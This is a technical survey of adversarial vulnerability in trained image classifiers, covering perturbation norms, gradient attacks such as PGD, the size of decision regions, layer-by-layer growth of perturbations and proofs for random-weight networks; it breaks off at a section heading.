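# Adversarial vulnerability of trained classifiers and the size of target regions

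## Decision regions, small perturbations and how their sizes are measured

A trained classifier is adversarially vulnerable if a small, deliberately chosen change to an input can change the label it assigns. The change may be too slight for a person to see. Most research on the subject uses images, and much of it concerns how far an input has to move before it gets any other label, and how much farther it has to move to get a specific label that an attacker has chosen.

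*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which gave adversarial examples their name, treats a classifier as a function from vectors of pixel values to a finite set of labels. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an image with n values is a point in the n-dimensional cube $[0,1]^n$. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is 28 pixels on a side, so n = 784. A colour photograph has three values per pixel, so at 224 by 224 pixels n = 150,528. The network computes one score per label and outputs the label with the highest score. The margin is the difference between the two highest scores.

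A label's decision region is the set of all inputs that the classifier gives that label. The regions together fill the cube, because the classifier labels every point in it, including the vast majority, which look like television static. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between two classes as the set of points where their scores are equal. With three or more classes, only the points where those two scores are also higher than all the others separate the two regions. The adversarial distance of an input is the length of the shortest step that takes it out of its region.

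### The first demonstrations

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest perturbation r that would make a classifier assign a chosen label l to the image x + r, with every pixel value staying between 0 and 1. They could not solve this exactly for a deep network, so they used an approximate numerical search, which worked on every sample they tried. For AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, they showed randomly chosen images that the network labelled "ostrich" after changes averaging about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale. A later survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), credits them with the first demonstration of such perturbations on deep networks.

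Biggio, Corona and colleagues approached the problem from computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013). They trained a linear support vector machine (a classifier with a flat boundary) to tell two handwritten digits apart, then used its gradient to alter an image of a "3" until the machine classified it as a "7". The altered image only weakly resembled a 7.

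Both results are old, but the problem is still unsolved. Adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs perturbed to cause errors, makes networks more robust but less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary models, finds that the newest robust models have narrowed this accuracy gap, but it is still substantial.

### Norms and mean squared error

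Researchers commonly measure the length of a perturbation r with coordinates $r_1, \dots, r_n$ in one of three ways. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates. The l2, or Euclidean, norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate. Lengths here are Euclidean unless another norm is named.

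Euclidean length is awkward for comparing images of different resolution, since it grows with the number of pixels even when each pixel changes by the same amount. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, therefore use the mean squared error (MSE), the squared Euclidean length divided by n. Turned round, this gives

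$$\|r\|_2 = \sqrt{n \cdot \mathrm{MSE}}.$$

If every coordinate changes by 0.01, the MSE is 0.0001 and the l-infinity norm is 0.01 at any resolution, but the Euclidean length is 0.28 for an MNIST digit and 3.9 for the colour photograph. A perturbation's Euclidean length can therefore grow while its MSE shrinks as resolution increases, so a claim that images become "more vulnerable" with resolution means little unless the reader knows which of the two measures it uses. Szegedy and colleagues report the square root of the MSE. Their typical MNIST figure of 0.06 corresponds to a Euclidean length of 0.06 × 28, or about 1.7.

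### Attacks, and why they give only upper bounds

An untargeted attack searches for a small change that produces any other label, and a targeted attack for one that produces a label chosen in advance. The untargeted distance is the smallest of the targeted distances over all the other labels, so reaching a chosen class requires at least as large a change as reaching the nearest one.

Most attacks follow the input gradient, the vector of rates at which an output changes with each input coordinate. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a single gradient step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the many-step version standard under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts at or near the image and computes the gradient of the loss, a number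 that rises as the network's output gets worse. Under an l-infinity limit, the attacker then moves every coordinate by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. If the result is farther from the original image than allowed, the attacker projects it back to the nearest allowed point. The attacker then repeats these steps. Restarting from several random points guards against the search getting stuck.

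A successful attack of length 2 proves that the adversarial distance is at most 2, though a shorter attack may exist. A failed attack proves nothing about the distance. For example, when Biggio and colleagues modified malicious PDF files to evade detection, their gradient search got past linear classifiers with as few as 5 to 10 added keywords, while neural networks seemed much more robust. But the networks' output was nearly flat far from the boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped almost where it had started. Adding a term that pulled the search towards known harmless files gave it a usable direction.

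How much an attack overestimates the minimum distance depends on the attack and the network, and can be measured exactly only for small networks. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used formal verification to compute true minimum distances on small networks, and one strong attack often came within 6.6% to 13% of them. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared the distances found by PGD with certified lower bounds, which are distances within which no adversarial example can exist. For ordinary and adversarially trained MNIST networks, the certified distance was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the one PGD found, and the true minimum lies between the two. That experiment used only ten images per dataset, and much of the gap may come from weak certificates rather than weak attacks. Closing the gap in general looks hopeless.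 *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) explains that checking robustness exactly is NP-complete for networks that use the common ReLU unit (which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise), and that even some approximations are provably hard.

There is some evidence that PGD finds nearly the highest loss that gradient methods can reach. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly bunched, with no outliers, but they noted that isolated, much worse points could still exist. Stronger attacks still cause slightly more errors. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists robust classifiers of ImageNet photographs under an l-infinity limit of 4/255. One of them correctly classifies 75.0% of clean images, 56.1% after PGD, and 53.6% after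 AutoAttack, a fixed battery of several attacks. A study that used only PGD would have overstated that model's robustness by 2.5 percentage points.

### The linear classifier, with numbers

A linear classifier with two labels shows why a small change to an input can change its label. It computes a score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is a vector of weights and $b$ is a constant, and the sign of the score decides the label. Suppose the input has $n = 784$ coordinates, every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and the score is 3.

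Suppose the attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε. The best choice is to lower every coordinate that has a positive weight and raise every coordinate that has a negative one. Each coordinate then contributes ε times the size of its weight, and the score falls by

$$\epsilon \, (|w_1| + \dots + |w_n|) = \epsilon \, \|w\|_1.$$

Here $\|w\|_1$ is 784 × 0.05 = 39.2. With ε = 0.1 the score drops by 3.92, from 3 to −0.92, and the label flips. The smallest ε that suffices is 3/39.2, or about 0.077.

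Goodfellow and colleagues express the shift in terms of the dimension n. If the average weight has size m, the shift is εmn, which grows in proportion to n while no coordinate moves by more than ε. The growth is proportional only if the weights keep their size as n grows. Designers usually scale initial weights down like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and then the shift grows like $\sqrt{n}$, which is slower but still without limit. They tested the calculation on a logistic regression (a linear classifier with a probability as its output) that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. At ε = 0.25 its error was 99%. A change of this size has a Euclidean length of 7 and is visible, though people can still read the digits.

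The shortest Euclidean path to the boundary runs along w and has length $|s(x)|/\|w\|_2$. In the example $\|w\|_2$ is 1.4, so the distance is 3/1.4 ≈ 2.1. A random unit vector v in n dimensions is nearly perpendicular to w. The product $w \cdot v$ averages zero, and its typical size is $\|w\|_2/\sqrt{n}$. Moving along v therefore changes the score about $\sqrt{n}$ times less per unit than moving along w, so the step has to be about $\sqrt{n}$ times longer. With n = 784, that is about 60 units. The longest diagonal of the cube is only 28, so a typical random direction leaves the space of valid images before the label changes.

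Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a more general version. They let the attacker choose the best direction inside a random subspace of dimension m, and showed that for linear classifiers the required step is about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times the worst-case distance. If the subspace has 1% of the full dimension, the step is therefore only about 10 times the worst-case distance. The result extends to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They tested it on four image networks with m from n down to n/100, and the average ratio of measured to predicted distance stayed between 1.00 and 1.10. This is good evidence for subspaces of moderate size, but weaker evidence for a single random direction (m = 1), where the constants in the theorem are much looser.

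The exact factor also depends on how often random noise must cause an error before it counts as successful. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs tolerated at least 15 times more random noise than adversarial perturbation, where $\sqrt{n}$ would suggest 50. The paper used the noise size at which 1% of random directions cause an error, and those directions need a shorter step than typical ones.

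Neural networks can be far more sensitive to adversarial perturbations than to random noise of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues raised the error rates of three MNIST networks to 100% with perturbations of root-mean-square size about 0.06. Gaussian noise of the same size gave error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%, compared with 2.0% to 2.1% on clean test images.

### Three meanings of the size of a region

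Whether the regions of wrong labels are tiny, as one might conclude from such figures, depends on what "size" means, and the literature uses at least three meanings.

*Volume share* is the fraction of the cube that a region fills, or equivalently the chance that an image with uniformly random pixel values falls in it. *Probability under noise* is the chance that a given image plus Gaussian noise falls in the region, and it depends on both the image and the noise strength. *Probability under the data* is the chance that a new image from the same source as the training set falls in the region, which can be estimated from a test set.

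The linear classifier shows how much the first two measures can differ. If b is chosen so that the boundary passes through the centre of the cube, each region has exactly half of the volume by symmetry. When Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.06 per coordinate is added to the earlier input at distance 2.1 from the boundary, only the component of the noise along w matters. To cross the boundary, that component would have to be about 36 standard deviations from its mean, which has a probability below $10^{-270}$. The other region fills half of the input space, and this noise will practically never reach it, but a step of modest length in the right direction will.

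*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) makes a recurring argument that the adversarial volume around an image must be very small, since otherwise a few samples of random noise would hit it. That seems right for noise around one image, but it does not imply that the region has a small volume share. Szegedy and colleagues made a related guess that adversarial inputs might have extremely low probability and yet lie near every test image, much as rational numbers lie near every real number. This comparison cannot be literally true of a network whose scores vary continuously, because any input with a positive margin has a small ball around it in which the label never changes. The explanation also does not need such a complex structure, since a single flat boundary passing close to the data would be enough.

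A label's share of the data can also differ greatly from its share of the volume. An accurate digit classifier gives each of its ten labels to about a tenth of a balanced test set, but it could in principle give one label to nearly all of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimate that the images of a class occupy a volume that shrinks exponentially with n, so test images provide very little information about volume share. The distinction also matters for theorems. The isoperimetric inequality, which sets a minimum on how much a set grows when all nearby points are added, applies most directly to volume share, while results on noise concern the surroundings of individual images.

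### Random initialisation and the untrained network

Practitioners usually initialize a network by drawing each weight independently from a distribution with mean zero, often a Gaussian, and a variance of about 1/n or 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. The randomness allows different units to learn different things, and the scaling keeps signals from growing or shrinking too much as they pass through the layers. The network is therefore already a classifier before the first training step, with scores, boundaries and regions that do not depend on the training data.

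An untrained network of the same architecture is a useful baseline. If its inputs are just as easy to push across a boundary, then training cannot be the whole explanation, and the number of inputs, the architecture or the scale of the weights becomes the more likely cause. The linear case suggests that inputs can lie close to a boundary without any training. If a linear classifier has n random weights with variance 1/n and b is zero, its weight vector has length close to 1. The score of an input x then has typical size $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$, which is also the typical distance from x to the boundary. An MNIST digit has a Euclidean length of roughly 9, so this distance is about 0.3.

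Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples that change the prediction from those that make it wrong. Only the first kind is meaningful for an untrained network, because its labels are arbitrary. A fair comparison of a network before and after training also has to measure the distance to the decision boundary, or the margin together with the input gradient. The gradient alone can mislead, because multiplying all the scores by ten makes every gradient and every margin ten times larger without moving any boundary.

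## How a perturbation grows from layer to layer

A linear classifier applies its weights to a perturbation once, whereas each layer of a deep network acts on the previous layer's output, so a small change to the input can grow, shrink and change direction many times before it reaches the scores.

### The product of Jacobians

A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a vector of constants $b$ (the biases), and applies a fixed function $\phi$, the activation function, to each coordinate of the result. Layer $\ell$ therefore computes

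$$x^{(\ell)} = \phi\left(W^{(\ell)} x^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}\right),$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the network's input. If the input to one layer changes by a small vector δ, the layer's output changes by about $DW\delta$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of $\phi$ at each unit. The matrix $DW$ is the layer's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. By the chain rule, a small perturbation r of the network's input changes the output of layer L by about

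$$J r = D^{(L)} W^{(L)} \cdots D^{(2)} W^{(2)} D^{(1)} W^{(1)} r.$$

With ReLU units, each slope is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, so multiplying $W$ by $D$ sets the rows for units that are off to zero. The formula is then exact until the perturbation is large enough to switch a unit on or off.

J stretches some directions more than others. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, is the maximum of $\|Jr\|/\|r\|$ over all directions of r, so it gives the worst-case growth. If J describes a single score, its only row is the input gradient, and $\sigma_1$ is the length of that gradient, which can depend on the number of inputs.

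A network with two inputs and two layers of two ReLU units is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose it has no biases and its weights are

$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input (0.6, 0.4), the first layer computes (0.2, 1.0). Both values are positive, so both units are on and $D^{(1)}$ is the identity matrix. The second layer computes (0.6, −1.0), and its ReLUs turn this into (0.6, 0). The second unit is off, and the Jacobian of the whole network is

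$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A step of length 0.01 that raises the first input and lowers the second by the same amount comes out with length 0.042. The growth factor, $3\sqrt{2}$ or about 4.24, is $\sigma_1$. A step that raises both inputs equally comes out with length zero, because the first layer sends it entirely to its second unit, which connects only to the unit that is off. The growth also depends on the input. At (0.4, 0.6) the first unit of the first layer is off as well, so J is zero and no sufficiently small step has any effect.

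### Average growth per layer

Since the layers multiply, it is natural to ask how much growth each contributes on average. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent (FTLE) of an input x is

$$\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{L} \log \sigma_1(J(x)),$$

with the natural logarithm. If it is positive, the most sensitive direction grows by an average factor of $e^{\lambda}$ per layer, and if it is negative, every direction shrinks overall. In the example λ is log(4.24)/2, or about 0.72, which is a factor of 2.06 per layer.

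The name comes from the study of dynamical systems, where time takes the place of depth. A system is chaotic if nearby starting points separate exponentially. Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, gives the example of a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at every step and drops its whole-number part. The gap between starting points 0.37 and 0.38 grows from 0.01 to 0.32 in five steps if 0 and 1 count as the same point. The exponent is log 2, about 0.69. But the gap cannot exceed 0.5, so even in a textbook chaotic system it grows exponentially only for a while.

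A Lyapunov exponent is defined as a limit over infinite time, but a network has a finite number of layers. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, puts the depth of current language models at between 6 and about 100 layers and therefore uses finite-time exponents instead.

Perturbations can also grow in a ReLU network without the network being chaotic. If every layer doubles its input, the exponent is again log 2, but the network is linear. Li (2018), in *Analysis on the Nonlinear Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore studies the angle of the hidden vector and ignores its length. Li proves that for two-dimensional ReLU networks there are weights that make the angle arbitrarily sensitive to the input, but does not establish whether ordinary weights do this.

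### Ordered and chaotic phases at initialisation

The theory for ordinary random weights is fairly complete when the layers are very wide. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) drew the weights of a layer with N inputs from a Gaussian with variance $\sigma_w^2/N$ and the biases from one with variance $\sigma_b^2$. Each unit then sums many nearly independent terms, so the inputs to the units of a layer follow a Gaussian distribution whose variance barely changes between random draws of the weights.

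This variance, q, settles to a fixed value $q^*$, often within about four layers. From then on, the squared length of a small random perturbation grows at each layer by an average factor of

$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2 \; \mathbb{E}\left[\phi'\left(\sqrt{q^*}\, z\right)^2\right],$$

where z is a standard Gaussian variable. The weights contribute the factor $\sigma_w^2$ and the activation function contributes its average squared slope. If $\chi_1$ is below 1 the network is in the ordered phase, in which any two inputs become more and more alike with depth. If it is above 1 the network is in the chaotic phase, in which nearby inputs separate until their correlation reaches a fixed value below 1. This takes about 20 layers. Simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer and the tanh activation function (a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1) agreed with the theory.

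For ReLU units, the slope is 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, so $\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2/2$ and the boundary between the phases is at $\sigma_w^2 = 2$. This corresponds to the weight variance of $2/n$ that practitioners commonly use. For tanh units without biases, the boundary is at $\sigma_w^2 = 1$, which corresponds to the other common choice, $1/n$.

Networks start near the boundary because those far from it are hard to train. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same factor $\chi_1$ multiplies the squared length of a training gradient at each layer it passes back through. Over 50 layers, the squared length falls to about 0.5% of its original value if $\chi_1$ is 0.9, and grows about 117 times if $\chi_1$ is 1.1. In the ordered phase, differences between inputs fade over a characteristic depth of $-1/\log \chi_1$ layers, which is 9.5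 layers at 0.9 and becomes infinite at the boundary. When Schoenholz and colleagues trained fully connected networks of many depths on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, training worked only if the network was not much deeper than this characteristic depth.

$\chi_1$ is an average over random directions, so it can underestimate how much an adversarial perturbation grows. A large $N \times N$ Gaussian matrix whose entries have variance $1/N$ roughly preserves the length of a random vector, but it doubles the length of a vector in the direction it stretches most. A network exactly on the boundary between order and chaos can therefore still amplify a well-chosen perturbation, and proofs about random networks have to account for this worst case.

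Li's numerical results for tanh networks also need some care, because Li kept the variance of each weight fixed as the layers got wider. Wider layers therefore had a larger $\sigma_w^2$, which by the formula of Poole and colleagues would push them towards chaos. Li found that positive exponents became more likely with width, and concludes that practical networks, being wide, behave chaotically. With the usual scaling, width alone would not make positive exponents more likely.

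### Ridges of large exponents in trained networks

The theory for wide random networks gives one growth factor for all inputs, but in a trained network of modest width the growth varies a lot between inputs. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) mapped this variation in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, using fully connected tanh networks with L hidden layers of N units each. Their first data set had 40,000 points in a plane, with a circle separating two classes. The networks learned from 90% of the points to output +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and every network reached at least 98% accuracy.

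When Storm and colleagues computed the exponent of the last hidden layer across the plane, they found ridges of large positive values along the circle. The ridges were clearest in narrow, deep networks. In the deep networks, the direction of greatest stretching was perpendicular to the ridge, so the network was most sensitive to changes that cross the boundary by the shortest route. The second singular value shrank exponentially with depth, so changes parallel to the boundary almost vanished, as changes in one direction did in the hand-worked example.

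More layers made the ridges sharper, but total growth along the ridge, measured by the product $L\lambda$, levelled off in deep networks. Storm and colleagues' explanation is that training requires the output to change by about 1 between neighbouring points on opposite sides of the boundary, and does not increase growth beyond what this requires. Consistent with this, $L\lambda$ levelled off at a higher value when the data points were closer together.

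Adding units to each layer had the opposite effect, and the ridges gradually disappeared as the networks got wider. In the limit of infinite width, training is equivalent to kernel regression, whose kernel (a fixed measure of similarity between inputs) does not depend on the training data. The hidden layers can then stay close to their random state while the network learns by changing its output weights. To test this, Storm and colleagues froze the random hidden weights of a network with two hidden layers and trained only the output weights. The classification error fell as the layers got wider, which shows that random hidden layers can be sufficient for classification. This is only indirect evidence about fully trained wide networks, because they did not measure how far the hidden weights moved, and full training still gave a lower error.

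The starting variance mattered less than one might expect from the theory of phases. Storm and colleagues trained networks with 8 hidden layers of 50 units, starting them slightly inside the ordered phase, on the boundary, or slightly inside the chaotic phase. In all three cases, the distribution of exponents over inputs was centred near zero after training, with positive values on the ridges and negative values elsewhere.

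They then trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units on MNIST, to an accuracy of 98.88%. The exponents were small or negative in the middle of each cluster of digits and clearly larger between the clusters. Test images with larger exponents were misclassified more often, and predictions for them were less certain across networks trained from different random starts. As a targeted attack turned a 9 into a 4, the exponent rose as the image approached the boundary and fell on the other side.

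Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, found the same match between ridges and decision boundaries in neural ODEs, which are networks that replace separate layers with continuous time. In their examples, the early part of the process straightened a curved boundary and the later part pulled the classes apart.

However, a boundary need not have a ridge. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, worked out the ideal classifier for two equally common Gaussian classes. Let $\rho$ be an input's signed distance from the boundary and $\alpha$ a constant that grows with the separation of the classes. A network that minimises squared error with targets of ±1 has the score $\tanh(\alpha \rho/2)$, which is steepest at the boundary. With cross-entropy, the loss that most image classifiers use, the ideal score is $\alpha \rho$.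 This score gives the same boundary but has no ridge, because its slope is $\alpha$ everywhere. With three classes, the growth of the output probabilities can have a local minimum on part of the boundary, and they reproduced this in a small trained network.

Storm and colleagues used squared error with targets of ±1 in their planar experiment, which is the favourable case. They also measured growth at the last hidden layer, where Panahi and colleagues can guarantee a ridge only under additional conditions. So it seems safer to treat large exponents as a frequent sign of a nearby boundary than as a definition of one.

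### The susceptibility ratio

Computing the largest singular value of a Jacobian is expensive for a large network with many outputs. Kent's measure, the susceptibility ratio, uses an actual attack instead. If h(x) is the vector of scores and δ the adversarial perturbation, the ratio for one input is

$$\psi = \frac{|h(x) - h(x + \delta)|}{|\delta|}.$$

Kent took the geometric mean of the ratio over many images and attack sizes to get one number for each model. The attack used five gradient steps to change the scores as much as possible, regardless of the label. A stronger search might have changed them more, so the ratio may underestimate the worst-case growth.

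Kent trained five ResNets on Food-101, a collection of food photographs in 101 classes. A ResNet is an image network in which each block adds its output to its input, so the block's Jacobian is the identity matrix plus a correction. The number in each network's name is its number of layers. The ratios were 781 for ResNet18, 791 for ResNet34, 854 for ResNet50, 893 for ResNet101 and 847 for ResNet152. ResNet152 has more than eight times as many layers as ResNet18, but its ratio is only 8% higher. In one test on ResNet18, perturbations of size 0.0001 grew by a factor of about 747 by the output, an average exponent of 0.368 per layer.

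The ratio stayed relatively stable when Kent varied the perturbation's size over three orders of magnitude. The product of Jacobians predicts this as long as the network is close to linear around the image, which suggests that the first-order approximation holds over a useful range of sizes.

Kent measured all lengths as root mean squares, so the absolute numbers are easy to misread. The output had 101 coordinates, and the input had 150,528 if the photographs had the usual 224 by 224 pixels. In that case, the Euclidean ratio is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{150{,}528/101}$, or about 39, and the 781 of ResNet18 becomes about 20. Most of the apparent growth comes from averaging the output change over far fewer coordinates than the input change.

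Kent also built convolutional networks without the additions of a ResNet. They had 2 to 64 layers and 32 to 256 channels (features computed at each image position). The ranges below cover all four channel counts.

| Layers | Untrained, on random noise | Trained, on food photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52–0.75 | 577–610 |
| 4 | 0.61–1.02 | 1,470–1,696 |
| 8 | 1.3–2.8 | 2,144–2,537 |
| 16 | 7.1–15.5 | 2,361–2,846 |
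| 32 | 92–135 | 2,988–3,257 |
| 64 | 49–96 | 2,046–3,103 |

In the untrained networks, the ratio rose roughly exponentially up to 32 layers and then dipped, which Kent did not explain. In the trained networks, it rose quickly and then flattened out, much as total growth did on the ridges in Storm and colleagues' work. The number of channels had little effect once the networks were trained.

The trained networks' ratios were roughly 800 to 1,200 times as high at two layers and 20 to 50 times as high at 32 or 64 layers. These differences do not show how training affects vulnerability, because the two groups of networks received different kinds of input and the ratio, like the input gradient on its own, does not account for the margin.

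### Growth in transformers

Recent measurements on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, suggest that a perturbation's growth in single layers can be a poor guide to its growth across the whole network. Each transformer block adds an update to a vector for every token (a word or part of a word). Farid measured how much the blocks stretch small changes to these vectors in two Pythia language models, one with 70 million parameters and 6 layers, the other with 160 million parameters and 12 layers. The models' developers published checkpoints from throughout training.

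Farid first measured how much each block stretches its most sensitive direction, relative to the growth of the vectors. Training raised the average exponent from 0.75 to 2.32 in the smaller model and from 0.59 to 2.17 in the larger one, so a typical block went from stretching that direction about twofold to about nine- or tenfold. But the exponent of the whole stack of layers, averaged over depth, rose only from 0.87 to about 1.1 in the smaller model and from 0.45 to 0.58 in the larger one.

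Growth accumulates fully from layer to layer only if the layers are aligned, meaning that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer triples the first coordinate and divides the second by three, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a largest singular value of 3, but together they leave every vector unchanged. Farid divided the logarithm of the actual growth by the logarithm of the growth that perfect alignment would give. Training lowered this ratio from 0.67 to 0.36 in the smaller model and from 0.52 to 0.22 in the larger one. With perfect alignment, the trained smaller model would have amplified a perturbation by a factor on the order of $10^8$, while the actual factor was about 1,000.

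A small increase in the average exponent has a large effect over many layers. An increase from 0.45 to 0.58 raises total growth over 12 layers from a factor of about 220 to about 1,050. These figures come from only eight prompts of 16 tokens each, and they apply to changes in internal vectors, which someone who can only alter the text cannot make freely.

Chaos in the long-run sense applies more naturally to models that repeatedly apply the same step. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) reports a slightly positive exponent, 0.196, for a recurrent language model with 96 million parameters. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signs of chaos in language models that reason step by step in text, where each output becomes part of the next input. Neither result applies directly to a classifier that processes an image once.

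### When growth changes the label

The label changes only if the scores change by more than the margin, however large the growth is. Suppose the network worked out by hand has two labels. The score of label A is the output of the first unit in the second layer, which is 0.6, and the score of label B is a constant 0.3. The margin is 0.3 and the growth is 4.24, so the label should change after a step of 0.3/4.24, or about 0.071. This is correct, since the two scores are equal at (0.55, 0.45). If B's constant score were −0.1, the growth would be the same, but no perturbation could change the label, because the output of a ReLU is never below zero.

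In general, the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary between labels A and B is

$$\|r\| \approx \frac{s_A(x) - s_B(x)}{\|\nabla (s_A - s_B)(x)\|},$$

the margin divided by the length of the gradient of the score difference. Growth that does not affect this difference is harmless. Panahi and colleagues construct a network whose hidden layer has a growth factor of 2.04 at a certain input, of which the final layer passes on only 0.42.

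Kent estimates the distance in a similar way from the susceptibility ratio. If the two highest of five scores are 2.1 and 0.6, the nearest tie is at 1.35 each, a root-mean-square change of 0.474 across the five scores. Dividing this by a ratio of 25 gives an estimated distance of 0.019. Kent warns that this substantially overestimates the distance within which no attack can succeed, because the ratio is an average over images and comes from imperfect attacks. The ratio is still useful for comparing models. At a perturbation size of 0.01, its correlation with accuracy under attack was −0.91.

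The estimate can also fail because the slope changes on the way to the boundary. In the two-class Gaussian example, dividing the score by its slope gives the exact distance $|\rho|$ for the cross-entropy network. For the squared-error network, the same division gives $\sinh(\alpha |\rho|)/\alpha$. At $\alpha |\rho| = 3$ this is 3.3 times the true distance, because the score is flat there and becomes steep only closer to the boundary.

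This makes one result in *Dynamics to decision* hard to interpret. Panahi and colleagues fine-tuned a small network on a two-dimensional data set to concentrate perturbation growth near the boundary. The median estimated distance to the boundary rose from 0.95 to 2.18 while accuracy stayed at about 97%, which they describe as improved robustness. But the fine-tuning also penalised any change to the original scores, which should have kept the boundary almost where it was. Much of the increase probably reflects a flatter slope away from the boundary, and only an attack or an exact calculation of the distances could show whether the inputs had become harder to misclassify.

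## Adversarial examples in networks with random weights

For a randomly initialised network, mathematicians can calculate the margin and how the gradient changes between an input and the decision boundary. Since 2020, several papers have proved that almost any input to such a network has an adversarial example very close to it, and another has proved that the example cannot be much closer.

### The random linear classifier as a model

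Most of the proofs compare the network with the random linear classifier met earlier, which has n independent Gaussian weights of variance 1/n and no constant term. Its gradient has a length close to 1, so the distance from an input x to the boundary is about the size of the score, or

$$|Z| \, \frac{\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. In half of all draws of the weights the boundary lies within 0.67 times $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$, and in 95% of them within 1.96 times. It lies within a tenth of $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$ in only 8% of draws.

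The ratio $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$ is the root-mean-square value of the input's coordinates, so it does not grow with resolution. Suppose a colour photograph with 150,528 values has a root mean square of 0.5. Its length is 194, but a typical boundary is about 0.5 away. Spread evenly over all the coordinates, that distance is a change of about 0.0013 in each, or a third of the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image. At a higher resolution, the Euclidean distance would stay the same and the MSE would fall in proportion to 1/n.

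The calculation and the theorems below ignore the limits the cube places on pixel values. Most pixels of an MNIST digit are black and can only get brighter, so about half of them cannot change in the desired direction. The usable part of the gradient is then roughly $1/\sqrt{2}$ times as long, and the boundary is about 1.4 times as far away.

### Why wide random networks are almost linear near an input

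The simplest explanation comes from Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. Their network has one hidden layer of k units and the output

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i \, \psi(w_i \cdot x),$$

whose sign decides the label. The entries of each $w_i$ are Gaussian with variance 1/n, each $a_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and ψ is the activation function. They scale the input to length $\sqrt{n}$, so each $w_i \cdot x$ is a standard Gaussian variable and the linear estimate puts the boundary about 1 away.

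Because the signs are random, most of the sum cancels and the output is about 1 in size. The gradient's length is also about 1, for the same reason. A step of length about 1 would be enough to change the label if the gradient stayed the same along the way, so whether such a step is enough depends on how quickly the gradient changes.

For a smooth activation function, how quickly the gradient changes depends on the second derivative of f. Along a fixed direction u, the second derivative is a sum of terms proportional to $a_i (w_i \cdot u)^2$. Each square is about 1/n, and the random signs again cancel most of the sum, so the total is about 1/n. In the worst direction it can be about $\sqrt{n}$ times larger, or $1/\sqrt{n}$ up to logarithmic factors. A step of length 1 therefore changes the gradient by only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the gradient's length. The function stays close to linear until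 the step is comparable to $\sqrt{n}$, the length of the input.

A ReLU has no second derivative at zero, and the gradient of a ReLU network changes only when units switch on or off. A step of length 1 in a direction unrelated to the weights turns the input by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ radians, and each unit switches with probability equal to that angle divided by π. For n = 784, 1.1% of the units switch, which changes the gradient by about 15% of its length. For n = 150,528, 0.08% of the units switch and the gradient changes by 4% of its length. The hard part of the proof is showing that the change stays small for every direction at once, since the attacker chooses the direction after seeing the weights.

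### Upper bounds for fully connected networks

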